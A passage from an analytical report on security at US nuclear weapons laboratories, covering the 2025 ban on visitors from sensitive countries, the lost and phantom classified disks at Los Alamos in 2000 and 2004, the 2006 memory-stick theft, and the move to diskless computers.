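Congress re-enacted the ban on 18 December 2025 as section 6222 of title 10, which covers the armed forces. The Washington Times (2025) listed it among the new measures in that year's defence act, although it had already been in force for eight months. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries* prohibits DOE from admitting citizens or agents of the four countries to non-public areas of facilities that directly support the NNSA's work. These include parts of the weapons laboratories, the plants that make nuclear weapons and certain sites that support naval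 reactors.

To waive the ban for someone, the Secretary must certify to Congress at least 30 days before the visit that:

- admitting the person serves American national security;
- the person will see no classified information or Restricted Data;
- DOE has consulted other relevant agencies about reducing the risks;
- the background check found no previously unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries.

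The ban does not cover American citizens, lawful permanent residents, international nuclear inspectors, or participants in certain exchanges under nonproliferation treaties. It also excludes facilities that are not directly associated with the NNSA's mission or funded to carry it out. People from other countries on DOE's sensitive list may still visit after a check of FBI and intelligence records, which Congress thinks should take no more than 15 days.

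In its *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*, Los Alamos National Laboratory told outside scientists who run experiments at its neutron facilities how it would apply the ban. It would withdraw physical and computer access from citizens of the four countries whose existing permission ran past 14 April 2025. The current law mentions only admission to places, so withdrawing computer access goes further than its wording strictly requires. Dual citizens of the United States and one of the four countries could still come, as could permanent residents.

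Los Alamos would still accept research proposals from teams that included citizens of the four countries, provided that other members did the work on site. A physicist in Beijing could therefore help plan an experiment but not attend it or log in remotely. This preserves some of the scientific contact that the Rudman panel valued.

The ban is closer to Hamre's idea of guarding the islands than the 1999 rules were, because it concentrates on facilities that support nuclear weapons work and leaves the open laboratories alone. But it removes most of the discretion he wanted laboratory directors to have. The argument for a ban is that a background check can find past ties but not pressure that a government may apply later. Supporters of wider restrictions cite a Chinese law that they say requires citizens to help the intelligence services when asked. An argument against a ban on foreign visitors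 is that it would not have covered Wen Ho Lee or Peter Lee.

### Proposals to extend the ban

Some members of Congress want the restrictions to cover all 17 of DOE's national laboratories, most of which do no classified work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025) would do this and add Cuba to the four countries. In January 2026, eleven senators urged the Energy Secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the laboratories altogether. They said about 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, were approved for access in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs over AI security risk*.

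Two of the senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, wrote again in June. According to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny*, they said DOE's data for fiscal 2025 showed about 1,900 short-term visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs. The figures show that many Chinese scientists still work in American laboratories. But they cover the whole laboratory system, and about half of that fiscal year came before the ban, so they do not show whether the ban has reduced access to the weapons sites. They also do not show whether anyone has stolen anything.

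Scott (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed using the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 to withhold money from national laboratories that admitted certain foreign visitors. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, noted in October that the House had since passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own.

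The full Senate failed by 50 votes to 46 in July to move the bill forward, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. In late November 2026, lawmakers were still deciding what to put in the final defence act, according to news published alongside Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. The December 2025 law therefore still governed who could enter the weapons laboratories.

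## Keeping count of classified disks and drives

While Congress and DOE argued over who could enter the laboratories, Los Alamos repeatedly lost track of classified disks and drives. In 2000 two hard drives containing weapons information went missing from a vault and were later found behind a photocopier. More items went missing in 2003 and early 2004, probably because staff had destroyed them without recording it. In July 2004 most work at the laboratory stopped, some of it for ten months, because of two more disks that seemed to be missing but had never existed.

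### How the counting works

Scientists use classified removable media to carry data between computers that have no secure connection. Because these media are easy to carry, they are also easy to lose or steal. An accountability system is meant to show where each disk is at any moment and who is responsible for it.

DOE ordered a strict version for all its sites on 23 July 2004, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). It covered media holding secret Restricted Data or anything more sensitive, which DOE came to call accountable media. Together with the bar codes that Los Alamos had introduced in 2000, the procedure works roughly like this:

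| Step | What staff do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering | Give each new disk its own number or bar code and enter it in a register | Someone makes a disk and never registers it, or registers a disk and never makes it |
| Custody | Keep the disk in an approved safe or vault under a trained custodian | Too many people can reach it, or nobody is sure who the custodian is |
| Checkout | Record who takes the disk and when it comes back | The borrower skips the log or passes the disk to a colleague |
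| Inventory | Check every disk against the register, at first once and then weekly | Someone signs the sheet without looking |
| Destruction | Destroy the disk and record this in the register | Nobody makes the record, so a destroyed disk looks like a stolen one |

An inventory checks the disks and drives on hand against a register, so a mistake in the register can make every later count wrong. It also counts objects, not copies of the information on them, so it would not have exposed Wen Ho Lee's tapes unless he had registered them himself.

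Los Alamos director John Browne (2000) told senators in *Security Issues at Los Alamos National Laboratory* that before 1991 every secret document needed its own identification and an inventory entry. As the number of documents grew, counting them took more staff time. The government dropped the inventory requirement for secret Restricted Data in 1992, and Los Alamos stopped its inventories the following year. By 2000, a hard drive full of secret weapons data required less paperwork than a single secret memo had ten years earlier.

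### The drives behind the photocopier

The Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST) is a DOE group that would find and disable a terrorist's nuclear device. It kept three identical emergency kits in a vault in X Division, where Lee had worked, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data* (2000). Each kit included hard drives about the size of a pack of cards for the team's laptops. The team was on call day and night and had often taken the drives away from Los Alamos.

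On the evening of 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, two team members got permission to enter the vault and move a kit to a safer place. The locked bag that should have held two of the kit's drives was empty. They replaced the missing drives with drives from another kit, moved the first kit and did not tell senior managers.

The fire then closed the laboratory until 22 May. That day at least one team member went back into the vault and again did not report the loss. The head of X Division learned of it on 31 May and Browne on 1 June, more than three weeks after the discovery. Browne's staff faxed DOE at 5:07 that afternoon.

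Energy Secretary Bill Richardson asked Howard Baker, a former Senate majority leader, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, to review what had gone wrong. Baker and Hamilton (2000) wrote in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* that staff should have reported the loss within eight hours. Some employees told them that the drives had not really been missing until 30 May, when staff established that nobody had sent them to another laboratory for an exercise. On that view, staff had reported the loss on time. Laboratory managers rejected this, and DOE's manual supports them, because it required anyone who knew of a "potential compromise" of secrets to report it immediately.

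Nobody could say when the drives had left the vault. The last formal count was in early January. Someone reportedly checked that they were there on 7 April but did not record it, and someone else may have seen them on 27 April. Browne had little confidence in either sighting, and the FBI suspected that the drives had been missing since 28 March, according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000).

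A checkout log would have narrowed this down, but the vault did not have one. A congressman said his hometown library kept better records, the Los Angeles Times (2000) reported. Browne said that 26 people could enter the vault alone and another 57 with an escort. Staff locked it when the custodian went to lunch, according to another Los Angeles Times article (2000), so the door was reasonably secure. But people who entered did not have to sign in or out, and they had to record removing a drive only if they took it beyond the vault, the restricted area around it and the wider secure zone.

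On 16 June searchers found both drives behind a photocopier in X Division, in a room they had already searched several times. One official speculated to the Los Angeles Times, in *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*, that someone had probably been afraid to come forward and dropped them there. Baker and Hamilton did not know whether the drives had been in the copy room all along or where else they might have been. Richardson said there was no evidence of espionage, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

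The loss happened after a year of intense attention to security. At the end of 1999 DOE's inspectors had rated Los Alamos "satisfactory", the best of their three grades. The loss happened partly because nobody was clearly responsible for NEST's security. Some DOE officials thought the laboratory was responsible, laboratory managers thought DOE was, and the laboratory's security staff believed NEST was exempt from their oversight.

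### Repairs and resentment

Browne's staff began bar-coding high-capacity media that held secret weapons data. They reviewed all 96 of the laboratory's vaults, changed the combinations, shortened the access lists and kept fuller records of entries and exits. Richardson ordered the laboratories to encrypt classified data on drives. Baker and Hamilton also wanted NEST to stop sharing its vault with another programme. They recommended classifying a large collection of secrets more strictly than any single document in it, because losing the whole collection would do more harm.

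These sensible changes covered most of the steps in the table. Baker and Hamilton were more worried about the staff, who had watched FBI agents put up crime-scene tape in their offices and question colleagues before a grand jury. Some colleagues had taken out second mortgages to pay for lawyers. Rules changed often and without consultation. Some employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks.

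The reviewers thought DOE's "zero tolerance" policy on security mistakes was making this worse, because people would be slower to report a mislaid disk if it could lead to prosecution. One employee advised them to offer an amnesty with a reasonable punishment if they wanted the truth about the drives. The policy remained in place after the review, and in 2002 John Hamre's commission was still asking DOE to soften it.

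Another employee said the laboratory had lost half its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) reported "a real exodus" from the main computer-science group but attributed it to better-paid jobs in the private sector. It also found that more people were turning down jobs at the laboratory. Programmers could easily find work in 2000, so it is hard to know how many left because of security.

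### The missing paperwork of 2003 and 2004

Most of the next losses involved items that had been destroyed without a record. In December 2003 the laboratory announced that it could not find ten classified disks, and the University of California ordered a halt to some computer operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. GAO later counted nine items and dated the loss to November, when staff were moving them to another building. DOE concluded that someone had probably destroyed them before the move.

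GAO also described a disk that investigators traced in March 2004 to an undocumented destruction. Route Fifty's *Los Alamos security breach prompts crackdown* dated the second incident to May, but may be referring to the same one. In both incidents the laboratory had marked the items for destruction, which makes it more likely that they were destroyed, but DOE could only infer this without a destruction record.

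After the 2003 loss, the laboratory counted its classified removable media and found more than 80,000 pieces. It then moved data to secure networks and destroyed the originals, which left about 35,000 pieces to track.

### July 2004

On 7 July 2004 staff reported two classified Zip disks, a thicker kind of floppy disk, missing. This looked worse than the earlier losses because nobody had marked these disks for destruction. The laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, told employees that if they could not keep track of classified material, they could not work there. His spokesman said someone might know where the disks were and be keeping quiet for fear of getting into trouble.

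A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Nanos stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July and almost everything else the next day. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), he was responding to a pattern of incidents as well as these two. The laboratory had reported 98 safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002.

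Laboratory and federal managers divided the work into 384 activities and graded them by how much harm an accident or security breach could do. The 341 low-risk activities included administration and unclassified computing. Another 25, such as light laboratory work, were moderately risky. The 18 high-risk activities included work with nuclear material or classified removable media. A few activities in each group continued under special federal supervision because they were too important to stop.

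Before low-risk work could restart, each employee had to meet a supervisor, commit to the rules and complete training. For other work, teams had to assess their own work and fix urgent problems. A board of laboratory and federal managers then checked the results, and both Nanos and the head of the local federal office had to approve the restart. High-risk work also needed an independent review. Only the Deputy Energy Secretary could allow work with classified removable media to resume.

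All the low-risk activities had permission to restart by 18 August. The rest took much longer:

| Date | Moderate-risk activities with permission to restart | High-risk activities with permission to restart |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2004 | 83% | 21% |
| 16 December 2004 | 100% | 47% |
| 3 February 2005 | 100% | 78% |
| 27 May 2005 | 100% | 100% |

### The other sites

On 23 July, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham ordered every DOE site to stop using accountable media until it had counted them all, trained its staff and put named custodians in charge. He did so without waiting to find out whether the problem was limited to Los Alamos. Outside inspectors had to confirm that the new procedures were in place before a site could resume using the media.

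Sandia had about 14,000 accountable items and found every one, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia restarts CREM operations* (2004). It received permission on 31 August to restart work with them, after a stoppage of almost six weeks, and added weekly counts. The search turned up one problem, at the NNSA's own office in Albuquerque, where staff found a discrepancy in the records for three electronic copies of a classified document, according to NNSA (2004). Linton Brooks, the head of the agency, asked the FBI for help.

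Nearly all the sites were working normally again within about six weeks. They reported total costs of $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore and $2.6 million at Sandia. Most sites estimated their costs, and some offices reported none because they regarded the counting as part of their ordinary work, so the real total was probably somewhat higher. The search still cost much less than the shutdown at Los Alamos.

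### Whether the two disks ever existed

Searchers at Los Alamos went through more than 2,000 safes and vaults. By mid-August, news reports citing an FBI investigation said the disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). Officials were not yet convinced. *Los Alamos Workers Axed* (2004) reports that they were still searching in mid-September, by which time five employees had lost their jobs over the disks and unsafe laboratory practices.

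DOE published its findings on 28 January 2005. Staff had recorded bar codes for two disks they never made, according to Fox News' *Missing Disks That Caused Los Alamos Scare Never Existed*, and a separate FBI investigation reached the same conclusion. GAO added that the employees responsible later falsified inventory records to hide the mistake. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, Nanos said that someone had signed an inventory sheet without counting anything. The laboratory said that a count might have solved the mystery quickly. It dismissed two people.

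There is good evidence that the disks never existed, though this is hard to prove. The belief that they existed rested on a register entry and a signed inventory, and investigators found that both were wrong. DOE also had no obvious motive to invent an innocent explanation, since it was severely criticising the university at the time. On the day it cleared the laboratory of losing secrets, it cut the university's management fee by well over half for poor control of classified material.

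An error in the first step went uncorrected because someone cheated in the fourth. The error was trivial, and the staff could have fixed it with a phone call. Nobody has shown that fear of punishment made them hide it, but Baker and Hamilton had warned four years earlier that people would behave this way.

### What the shutdown cost

Los Alamos estimated the cost at $121 million, and NNSA estimated it at up to $370 million. GAO accepted neither figure because the laboratory had not asked staff to record the time they lost during the first six months.

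The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat people who were partly back at work. GAO gave the example of a unit that spends $10,000 a day on pay and divides its time between low-risk work (40 per cent), moderate-risk work (50 per cent) and high-risk work (10 per cent). Once the low-risk work had restarted, the laboratory counted the remaining $6,000 a day as lost. NNSA counted the full $10,000 until the last high-risk activity restarted. NNSA also added a full share of the laboratory's overheads, while the laboratory left most of them out.

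GAO calculated that the laboratory's method would have given about $155 million if it had included the missing overheads. NNSA admitted that its own figure was too high. The cost was therefore probably between $155 million and $370 million, or roughly 8 to 19 per cent of what Los Alamos spent in a year. Some of this money was not wasted, since scientists who could not do experiments wrote papers and caught up on planning. Neither estimate includes the cost of later fixing the problems that the reviews found.

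The government paid most of the cost of the shutdown. NNSA found almost all the costs reasonable under the university's contract and challenged only $14.3 million. Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield, who chaired the House committee and subcommittee overseeing DOE, supported the shutdown but objected to taxpayers paying for it, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*.

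### What it delayed

Nuclear weapons work suffered most, because it relied on the dangerous facilities that stayed shut longest. The final design review for the refurbished W-76 warhead came three months late. There was a six-month delay in repairing an X-ray machine that photographs mock warheads as they implode. Los Alamos could not supply a component to Sandia, so Sandia could not build 300 of the neutron generators that every nuclear weapon needs. Livermore was likely to finish checking a backlog of cruise-missile detonators a year late.

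Some of the damage was to work outside weapons design. Los Alamos cancelled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, and some of them went into the field without it. It also made fewer plutonium heaters than planned for a NASA probe to Pluto, and NASA used old ones to make up the difference.

The exemptions prevented some worse delays. One allowed Los Alamos to ship nuclear fuel to France for a project. Officials said the project would otherwise have been delayed by several years and cost another $1 billion. Another let an employee finish calibrating radiation detectors in Greece before the Athens Olympics.

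Programme managers told GAO that almost all the work had caught up by the end of September 2005. They had reason to sound confident because they were responsible for the schedules, but defence officials mostly agreed with them. The weapons programmes caught up partly by dropping less important tests and leaving less time to analyse results, which worked because the tests produced few surprises.

### Whether it was worth it

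The reviews found 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait. GAO did not say how many concerned security, but many clearly concerned safety, so it would be unfair to blame the whole cost on two disks that never existed. The accidents did happen, and the head of the local federal office, who had arrived in April, thought the laboratory was ten years behind other DOE sites in working safely.

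The shutdown also improved how Los Alamos kept its disks. Staff destroyed about 15,000 pieces of classified removable media and moved the remaining 20,000 or so into 20 central libraries. Security specialists ran the libraries and at first counted the contents daily. Scientists no longer had to confirm that the disks they used were there, which directly addressed the problem of the false inventory.

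But Los Alamos could have made these improvements for much less money. The other sites stopped only their work with accountable media, counted the media and restarted within weeks. The head of the federal office had already discussed closing individual facilities one at a time for safety reasons, but he and the laboratory had not agreed on a plan before July. Stopping only the most dangerous experiments and work with classified media would have addressed most of the serious risks. Nanos may have wanted to shock the whole laboratory into taking the rules seriously, but if so, he probably did not succeed.

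By early 2005 the laboratory had suspended or dismissed more than a dozen people, including managers, according to Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management*. No survey seems to have measured morale, so the evidence for lasting harm is mostly anecdotal. There is better evidence that habits had not changed. Laboratory officials told GAO that staff knew the rules but thought them too cumbersome and not really necessary. In June 2005, days after the shutdown ended, an employee accidentally breathed in acid fumes and did not tell managers for seven weeks, despite having been in hospital.

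Stricter counting was imperfect elsewhere too. The Department of Energy's *Inspection Report on Internal Controls over Accountable Classified Removable Electronic Media* describes a later check at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which had passed its validation in August 2004. Inspectors found eight pieces of secret media that nobody had entered in the register, and the log for one safe did not support a claim that staff had counted its contents. The unregistered media were a modest failure, since all eight pieces were locked in approved safes. But the inspectors also found that a research partner of the laboratory had not disabled the ports through which its classified computers could write to portable devices.

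Los Alamos had a more serious breach in October 2006, when police searching a subcontractor's home found a memory stick and documents containing classified information. The subcontractor, who had a clearance, had taken the material from a highly classified part of the laboratory. Even a perfect weekly count might have missed this, because it covers only registered media and cannot show that someone has copied a file onto another device or printed it. To prevent that, the laboratory needed to control what people could copy from its computers.

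## Moving classified work to diskless computers

Diskless computers cannot write to disks or memory sticks. In 2000, DOE's computer specialists drew up a plan for adopting them. An Energy Secretary promised the change in 2004, and Los Alamos had converted most of its classified computers by September 2008. Before then, a subcontractor's employee had plugged a memory stick into one of the lab's classified computers and taken secrets home.

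### How the design works

An ordinary desktop computer keeps files on its own hard drive and can copy them to storage devices the user plugs in. A diskless workstation stores nothing itself, so the files stay on central servers, and the user reaches them over a network with a screen, keyboard and mouse.

At Los Alamos this was the classified "red" network, which at first did not reach everyone who handled secrets. Michael Anastasio, the laboratory's director, told a House subcommittee that the laboratory had extended it to another 33 per cent of the people who did classified work (*Testimony of Dr. Michael R. Anastasio*, 2008). He had become director in June 2006, when a consortium that included the University of California took over the laboratory's management contract.

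Laboratory staff also listed every USB and similar port on the classified computers and disabled it or controlled its use, because anyone could plug in a memory stick small enough for a key ring. Scientists who still needed a disk had to borrow one from a library. The newest kind of library was the "Super" vault-type room, where full-time security staff looked after both the disks and the servers. They kept the server cabinets locked, and opening one required either two people or a key that someone had to account for.

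GAO classed the removal of copying functions from classified computers as an engineered control, a technical measure that prevents a forbidden action. An administrative control is a rule, such as a ban on bringing in private memory sticks, and works only if people follow it. Los Alamos had long relied on rules, and in January 2007 Glenn Podonsky, DOE's chief health, safety and security officer, told Congress that the laboratory depended too much on them to protect its classified systems from insiders.

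### The plan of August 2000

In August 2000, two months after searchers found the missing hard drives, the chief information officers of Los Alamos and other DOE sites met at Livermore. Network Computing's *Watchdog* (2004) describes the meeting, drawing on a report by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group. The officers agreed that the main threat was a trusted insider who walked out with secrets. They drew up a schedule for removing portable media from classified computing by the end of the year, at a cost of $10 million to $15 million. They expected the change to raise DOE's confidence that it could stop such a person from low to near certainty.

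The change did not happen. In a letter to Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman, POGO said that the NNSA had "killed" the plan, and enclosed documents from the meeting. POGO had earlier reported that an NNSA representative feared it would hurt morale at the laboratories.

Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* quotes a 2000 memo by Peter Stockton, then a special assistant to Energy Secretary Bill Richardson. Stockton wrote that NNSA officials had shelved the plan for diskless computers because they thought it would hurt morale. They had instead offered a less secure "lockbox" that let users do more, and then an untested version of the technology. Stockton thought both reflected "the wants of the scientists" more than the needs of security.

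The documents POGO enclosed are good evidence that a plan existed. The evidence about why it failed is weaker, because Stockton later worked for POGO, so his account and POGO's are not independent. Morale was certainly a worry that summer, after the FBI's inquiry in X Division. When reporters asked about the decision in 2004, an NNSA spokeswoman did not deny it, but said it dated from the Clinton administration and she was not familiar with it.

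The estimate of $15 million for the whole weapons complex was probably too low, since Los Alamos alone still had 3,310 classified computers in January 2007. But even at ten times that estimate, the plan would have been cheaper than the 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos, which probably cost at least $155 million.

Clay Sell, Bodman's deputy, later gave Congress another reason why reforms of this period had little effect. Sell said Richardson had announced changes to the laboratories' security in a press release after the 1999 scandal, but DOE never wrote them into the directives that bind its contractors. His testimony is in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Security Concerns at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007).

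### Abraham's five years

Spencer Abraham, Richardson's successor, revived the idea on 7 May 2004. He proposed moving all classified desktop computing to diskless workstations over five years, starting with a search for a way to let weapons designers use them. In July, after Los Alamos reported two disks missing, he asked his deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, to look into speeding up the move, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004).

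Outsiders disagreed about whether five years was too long or too short. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told Nextgov that "it's not a five-year job". He pointed out that the intelligence agencies had removed portable media from their classified networks in the 1990s, after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be spying for Moscow. David Daoud, an analyst at the research firm IDC, thought DOE might need ten years. He wanted the department to explain its plan to the research community in more detail so engineers could work out what it involved.

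POGO called the timetable "ridiculously drawn out" and later said it had let the sense of urgency fade. Stockton also objected that Abraham might be in office for only five more months. He said laboratory employees were counting on this, as officials who disliked earlier reforms had done. Ronald Timm, a security contractor who had worked at one of DOE's laboratories for 15 years, said staff "would rather just do science" than protect it.

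Jim Danneskiold, a Los Alamos spokesman, responded to the charge of foot-dragging by saying that DOE's leaders were committed this time and that employees would not delay the work. Some groups at the laboratory already used workstations that had only a screen, keyboard and mouse. He did not explain why the rest of the laboratory needed five years to switch.

Other DOE sites had started too. The Y-12 nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used commercial software that made ordinary PCs run as diskless workstations and cost $200 to $600 per licence. Los Alamos had 2,203 networked classified computers for individual users in April 2007, so licences for all of them would have cost between about $440,000 and $1.3 million. The software was probably a small part of the job, because extending the red network and building secure rooms for the servers would have taken much more time and money.

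Linton Brooks, who ran the NNSA, told Congress in July 2004 that the laboratories would always need some removable media. He wanted to reduce the number of items so that staff could control each one, which was hard with tens of thousands. His goal was reasonable, but it did not require delaying other conversions until the most difficult computers were ready. POGO said that the most sensitive weapons data, known as Sigma 14 and Sigma 15, were supposed to be moved to diskless computers first.

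### The theft from the vault-type room

The woman who took the documents had worked at Los Alamos as a student from 2001 until April 2005, when she joined a subcontractor. From the end of August 2005 she spent a year in a vault-type room, scanning and indexing old technical papers for an archive. She had a Q clearance and had been trained for the job. POGO said she also had access to Sigma 15 data, which it thought absurd for such a junior employee.

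*Testimony of Michael Anastasio* (2007), delivered three months after the discovery, gives the fullest account of what she did. FBI specialists found that someone had plugged a memory stick into a classified workstation in the room. At two o'clock that afternoon, someone sent a large print job to the printer next to her work area. Someone removed the stick on a later day, but the specialists could not tell how often it had been removed and replaced in between.

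The laboratory did not notice, and her employer laid her off after the scanning project ended on 31 August 2006. On 17 October, Los Alamos County police searched her home in a drug investigation of another resident and seized three memory sticks. Two days later they found a document with classified markings on one of the sticks and called the laboratory, and the FBI took over the case. On the evening of 20 October, FBI agents searched the home and found a tote bag with 228 printed sheets, some of them marked classified.

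Published figures for the size of the theft differ but are mostly consistent. POGO counted 456 pages on paper, equivalent to 228 double-sided sheets, and 408 classified documents on the memory sticks. Representative Ed Whitfield told the subcommittee that the total was 1,588 paper and electronic pages. If both counts are right, the sticks held about 1,130 pages. That would have filled only part of a one-gigabyte stick. DOE's Inspector General, Gregory Friedman, told the same hearing that a stick of that size could hold as much as two filing cabinets.

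She told investigators that she was behind on a deadline and had taken the material home to catch up. Anastasio said the forensic evidence was consistent with her account. The FBI was still investigating in January 2007, and Friedman warned that nobody might ever know the full extent of the damage.

Anastasio blamed three failures. Her escorts had not watched and listened to her at all times, as they should have. Nobody had limited her to the equipment she needed for scanning. The laboratory had handled open USB ports inconsistently.

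Friedman's inquiry also found that the computers that had held the stolen files were in an unlocked rack, so anyone in the room could reach their open ports. It found that some people had access to classified computers they were not entitled to use, and that staff had brought equipment into classified areas without approval. System administrators could override security controls and were in effect supervising themselves.

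The laboratory had also had a warning about open ports. In about March 2006, while she was still working in the vault-type room, staff disagreed in a series of emails about whether the ports were a serious risk, and nobody settled the question. Friedman thought this was typical of Los Alamos, which often identified problems but failed to finish fixing them.

A finished diskless system would have blocked the memory stick but not the printer, so she could still have taken the 228 sheets. The laboratory could have blocked the stick without finishing the conversion by locking the rack and closing the ports, which Friedman described as simple and cheap.

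### Glue in the ports

Anastasio halted all classified scanning, disciplined 24 employees and had staff physically disable more than 5,800 USB ports and 1,400 FireWire ports, which also transfer data at high speed. Software had already switched off many of the ports, and workers often filled the sockets with glue as a second barrier. At the hearing, Representative Greg Walden held up a tube of the glue and asked why the government bought computers with ports it did not want. Danielle Brian, POGO's director, said the people who ordered computers at Los Alamos had not been talking to the people responsible for computer security.

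On 8 November 2006 Sell ordered every DOE site with classified computers to strengthen their protection, including the control of ports, by 15 January 2007. When an NNSA team arrived at Los Alamos on 8 January to check, it found that the laboratory was not complying, and the agency withdrew the team. Later that month Los Alamos suspended non-essential classified computing for at least 48 hours. The laboratory complied on 22 January, a week late and after every other site. A federal team then checked all of its vaults and vault-type rooms and confirmed that the controls were in place.

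By April 2007 the only classified computers at Los Alamos with open ports belonged to the nuclear emergency response teams, according to Anastasio's *Responses to Questions from the Honorable Ed Whitfield* (2007). These teams, one of which had lost the hard drives in 2000, need portable equipment that works anywhere.

Los Alamos also tried to catch people carrying secrets out. Escorts now had to search the belongings of anyone they took in or out of a vault-type room. Random searches of employees near security areas rose from about ten a day to more than 200 by 2008. But 12,000 to 14,000 people worked at the laboratory each day, so guards were searching fewer than one in fifty, and someone who smuggled out papers only once would probably not be searched.

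### Converting the machines

The consortium that took over in 2006 found that the diskless project did not have enough money for most of the work. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* (2008) quotes Charlotte Lindsey, who ran the project, as saying that "no additional funding was initially identified". Her team relied on two projects that the laboratory was already paying for, the expansion of the red network and the first Super vault-type room, and beat its target for the 2007 fiscal year.

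By then DOE and the NNSA had set a deadline of 30 September 2008, about seven months before Abraham's original five-year period would have ended. The deadline became easier to meet as the laboratory connected more of its computers to the red network and got rid of others. Between January and April 2007 the number of classified computers fell from 3,310 to 2,912. The laboratory attributed the drop partly to deliberate cuts and partly to changes in its research.

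The computers without a network connection were the hardest to convert, since a diskless workstation needs to connect to a server. Los Alamos had 320 of them in January 2007 and 259 in April, made up of 198 desktops, 54 laptops and seven custom-built experimental devices. Nine of the 14 technical areas that used them had no networked classified computers. Some scientists took laptops to experiments in remote parts of the site and, like disks, the laptops had to be locked in a media library when not in use.

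Anyone who wanted to keep an ordinary classified computer had to apply for an exemption. The laboratory then considered:

- whether it could do without the workstation;
- whether staff could move and do the work somewhere else;
- whether the need justified the expense;
- whether the exemption had to be permanent.

These tests were sensible because they made people consider alternatives before asking for an exception. They also allowed for experiments that a diskless computer could not handle. When the laboratory granted exceptions, it added physical protection and tracked the machines more closely.

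On 25 September 2008, five days before the deadline, Anastasio told Congress that the laboratory had converted 94 per cent of the single-user classified workstations it planned to convert. He did not give the number of machines, and the percentage excludes servers, which were never part of the target. The laboratory had converted most of its classified desktops in about two and a half years. This supports POGO's complaint that five years was too slow, but it also suggests that the plan to convert the whole weapons complex within a few months in 2000 was unrealistic.

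### Fewer and larger vaults

At the beginning of 2007, Los Alamos stored classified material in 142 vaults and vault-type rooms across a site of about 40 square miles. Anastasio wanted to move the contents of many of them into a few Super vault-type rooms run by security specialists. The specialists would report to a central security office instead of to the scientists whose work they supported.

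The first Super vault-type room opened in September 2007. The laboratory expected it to replace at least six vault-type rooms and five media libraries. Managers looked for other rooms to close, starting with those that held only servers and network equipment. If a room was too old to bring up to standard at a reasonable cost, they moved its contents to a newer one.

In January 2007 Sell told Congress that cutting the laboratory's vault-type rooms from 139 to 100 might mean giving up a third of the work the government wanted done. By September 2008 Los Alamos had 108 and was still carrying out its main programmes. Anastasio described this as a reduction of more than 30 per cent, but going from 142 to 108 is a cut of 24 per cent. He planned to open four more Super rooms by early 2010 and bring the total reduction above 40 per cent, which would leave fewer than 86 rooms.

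The number of vaults and vault-type rooms is a poor way to compare sites. Livermore, Sandia and the Pantex plant each had more than 200 in April 2007, and none of them had Los Alamos's record of lost disks. The more important change at Los Alamos was probably putting full-time security staff in charge of the rooms. They had less reason to skip a count because counting was part of their job.

### Two counts of the same disks

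GAO and Anastasio gave very different figures for how far the laboratory had cut its classified disks and drives. GAO reported a fall from 87,000 pieces of accountable media to about 4,300 by March 2008, a cut of 95 per cent. Anastasio reported a fall from nearly 12,000 in June 2006 to about 3,900 at the end of August 2008, a cut of 67 per cent.

The two sets of figures match for 2008, when the laboratory was still reducing its stock, but they start at different dates. Anastasio counted from the month he took over. GAO's summary gives no date for the 87,000, but the figure probably goes back to the count that Los Alamos made after losing track of several disks in late 2003. Officials said in 2004 that they had destroyed 50,000 pieces, or 60 per cent of the stock, since December 2003, which implies that they had started with about 83,000.

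The definition also seems to have changed. The count after the 2003 loss included all classified removable media, while "accountable media" meant only items subject to DOE's July 2004 tracking order. GAO called its starting figure "accountable media," though it probably included many items that the order would not have covered.

| Date | Pieces at Los Alamos | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
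| After the loss of late 2003 | More than 80,000 | All classified removable media |
| Mid-2004 | About 35,000 | All classified removable media, after a first round of destruction |
| Early 2005 | About 20,000 | What remained after the shutdown, in 20 central libraries |
| June 2006 | Nearly 12,000 | Accountable media |
| March 2008 | About 4,300 | Accountable media |
| End of August 2008 | About 3,900 | Accountable media |

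Most of the reduction therefore came from destroying old disks, before Anastasio took over and before most of the diskless conversion. The conversion helped by preventing scientists from making new disks as custodians destroyed old ones.

### What diskless computers do not stop

Converting a computer closes off one way of removing secrets and makes another less likely, but it leaves several untouched.

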